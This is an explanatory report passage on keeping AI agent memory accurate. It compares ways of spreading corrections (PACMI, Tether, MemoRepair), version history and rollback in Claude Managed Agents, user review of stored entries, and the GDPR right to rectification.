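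Models may not apply such a rule reliably on their own. Li and colleagues gave four models a possible memory entry and a later situation, and asked them to choose whether to save the entry, use it only once, check an outside source or ask the user. When the prompt only defined the four options, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 94% of the cases that needed an outside check but 50% of those that needed a question to the user. Every model did better on outside checks than on user questions under every prompt, but there were only 18 cases of one kind and 12 of the other, so most of the gaps could be due to chance.

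In the test where models could either act on a note or ask the user, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, while Gemma 4 31B never asked. Because models can differ this much, a developer who wants consistent behaviour would do better to have the software require confirmation for particular actions than to leave the choice to the model.

Too many questions would also defeat the purpose of memory, and users may start to click "yes" without reading.

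### How PACMI spreads a correction

Hospitals have no good way to make a correction reach every note and decision that depends on the error. In agent memory, each entry could link to the entries based on it, and the agent could follow those links to correct them too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, designed a system that gives each entry one of four validity states and deletes nothing. An entry's state raises or lowers its score when the software retrieves entries for a question about the present.

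| State | Meaning | Change in retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The entry can support current answers | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | The entry rests on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The entry is useful mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced the entry | −0.22 |

Suppose a man took a blood thinner until March. His assistant has stored "takes a blood thinner", which supports a second entry, "is at risk of bleeding". The assistant has used the second entry to decide against recommending ibuprofen and has saved that decision as a third entry.

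When he mentions that he has stopped taking his blood thinner, a model compares this with the stored entries and classifies how each one relates to it, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. The entry about the drug becomes "superseded", and PACMI then follows the links from it. A "supports" link changes the linked entry to "needs verification", and a "used-by" link changes the linked decision to "historical only". If two paths reach the same entry, that entry takes whichever state is further down the table. An entry about his wife's blood thinner stays active despite its similar wording, because no link connects it to the entry about his.

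Before answering a question, PACMI also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If so, it adds the old and current facts to the prompt so that the model can correct the user.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 invented cases, each with six stored entries, one new fact and three questions.

| Method | Current fact | Question that assumes the old fact | Past fact |
|---|---|---|---|
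| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Linked notes without validity states | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Model rewrites old entries | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| Search by meaning only | 95% | 28% | 100% |

PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the next best method. Most of the advantage came from checking the question's assumption. Without this check, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions that assumed the old fact. Without spreading changes along the links, it made 11 errors in total instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). The store had only six entries, so the new fact usually reached the model anyway, and spreading may matter more in a larger store.

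The researchers gave PACMI a complete map of which entries depended on which, but they didn't give it to the competing methods. Real conversations don't come with such a map, which is the main obstacle to using PACMI. Every test case also had the same chain of three entries, and everything further down the chain needed to change. The test therefore couldn't show whether PACMI would wrongly demote an entry that has other support. For example, the man might also have a stomach ulcer, which would be a good reason to keep avoiding ibuprofen.

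The test also covers only facts that were once true. If the man never took a blood thinner, the entry shouldn't remain available as history, because the assistant might later say that he used to take one. PACMI's software has separate states for contradicted entries, but the researchers did not test those states.

PACMI made 400 extra model calls in the test, while the other methods that updated their memory made 100 each. Most of PACMI's extra calls came from checking every question, so their number would grow with use even if the memory hardly changed.

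### Can software record the links itself?

Tether, a later system from the same lead author, records an entry's dependencies when it saves the entry. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* with simulated agents that publish software and other products. For example, a library might pass a safety check because a component it uses has a valid signing key. If someone later revokes the key, the announcement names only the key, so the old note that the library passed still looks valid.

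Tether follows the stored links and withdraws any "passed" result that depends on something that failed, which prompts the agent to check again. With ordinary memory, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of such a failure. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that rechecked everything.

These results depend on a complete record of the links. When users described the dependencies in a separate conversation, the unsafe share rose to 9.4% if that conversation came before the check and 22.1% if it came after. The agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items when Tether had recorded the whole chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model that often failed to record links and failures published 30% of the unsafe items even when users described the dependencies at the time of the check.

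A cruder method treated every earlier "passed" result as unconfirmed after any failure. It was just as safe as Tether for items affected by a failure elsewhere, but it needed 32% more checks. It may be the better choice for a small memory that seldom changes, because it needs no links.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by rebuilding the affected entries. The system first withdraws everything derived from a bad source, then restores only replacements that pass a check. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected material in use. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design and from having a complete record of dependencies. It produced valid replacements for only 5% to 45% of the items it tried to restore, depending on the test, so much of the withdrawn memory stayed out of use. Its repairs cost 57% to 76% as much as attempting every possible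 repair.

### Logs and rollback in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps old text much as a patient's chart does. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory file creates a version that nobody can edit and that remains even if someone deletes the file.

Each version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the file, when it happened and who made it. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four types of author: an agent session, a person, an automated service account, or a program using an access key. For an agent's change, the log identifies the session but not the person who started it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes this as a way to trace what an agent learned and where it came from. A developer would still have to read the session to find the sentence or tool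 result behind an entry.

There is no restore button, so the developer rolls back a change by retrieving the old version and writing its text into the file again. Because this creates another version, the mistake and its correction both stay in the history.

Rollback works best when somebody notices the error soon. Anthropic keeps versions for at least 30 days, and recent versions of each memory for longer, but older ones may disappear unless the developer exports them. The penicillin labels in the earlier follow-up returned after a median of 94 days, so 30 days could be too short to trace a similar error. Restoring one file doesn't change other files that drew on it, and it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

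Developers can limit the damage in advance by giving an agent read-only access to reference material. They can also have the dreaming process write its results to a new store and leave the original intact, which makes a bad consolidation much easier to reverse.

Old versions may contain passwords or private details, so developers can redact them. Redaction removes the text but keeps the record of who changed the file and when. An auditor can then see that a change took place but can no longer check whether it was right.

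### Letting users review their memory

Users can spot mistakes that no log would reveal, as patients can when they read their notes. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), one participant noticed that a companion agent treated occasional activities as regular habits because it relied too heavily on their first session. Checking against that session alone might not have exposed the mistake.

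User review is limited because it depends on people noticing unwanted entries and repairing them one at a time, as *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out. The paper also cites research in which people judged a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see what it remembered. That benefits the company, but it doesn't show that users corrected any entries, and a visible list could make them trust entries they haven't read.

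People also differ in how much control they want. One participant interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) thought controls over what the assistant shares between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", but still wanted a way to make it forget particular health symptoms. Seeing the one or two entries behind an important answer would take users less effort than working through a long settings page.

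*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could require companies to let users inspect and edit an agent's memory, and could prohibit companies from hiding the controls deep in a menu.

### The European right to rectification

Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to AI memory. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery that sells good sponge cake for a friend, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic. They treat this error as a problem of legal accuracy as well as bad service.

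The right to rectification is easiest to use for provable facts. According to *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, a person who requests a correction must provide objectively verifiable evidence that the new information is accurate. A prescription record could show that a man takes no blood thinner. An entry such as "has a fear of failure", which appears among the ChatGPT memories, is much harder to disprove. PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification*, a guide for researchers, also limits the right to objective facts, though it counts incomplete or misleading information as inaccurate.

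Accuracy can also depend on what the data is for. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Rules on Right of Rectification of Gender Identity* describes a case about a refugee's entry in an official register. The EU's highest court ruled that if the register's purpose was to identify the person, it should contain their lived gender identity rather than the one assigned at birth. By similar reasoning, "works at Corvida" could be accurate as a record of someone's past but inaccurate in a profile the assistant uses to answer questions today.

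For an ordinary mistake, editing the entry is faster than making a legal request. The legal right to correction matters more when the company doesn't show users everything it has stored, as with ChatGPT's summary page. But users who can't see an inference may never know there is anything to correct. When neither the user nor the company can prove whether an inference is true, an assistant could follow the US rule on disputed medical records and keep the note "User disputes this" beside it.

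### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Closest clinical practice | Evidence in agents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source on every entry | Showing where copied text came from | Agents rarely opened the source that mattered | Someone has to know which source to check |
| Original words or raw log | Keeping old notes in the chart | Original wording changed when some models asked the user | Stores more private information |
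| Expiry or recheck date | Examination section that starts empty each day | Models ignored end dates in one test and respected them in another | May remove facts that are still true |
| Confirmation before a costly action | Identity and site checks before surgery | Models differed greatly in how often they asked | Extra questions, which users may answer carelessly |
| Corrections that reach derived entries | None that works well | Tether cut unsafe publications from 62% to 0.3% | Missing links; extra computing |
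| Version history and rollback | Earlier notes remain readable | Rewriting old entries lost most answers about the past in the PACMI test | Cannot undo actions; old versions may hold private details |
| User review | Patients reading their notes | Little evidence on how often users correct entries | Takes effort; users may share the false belief |
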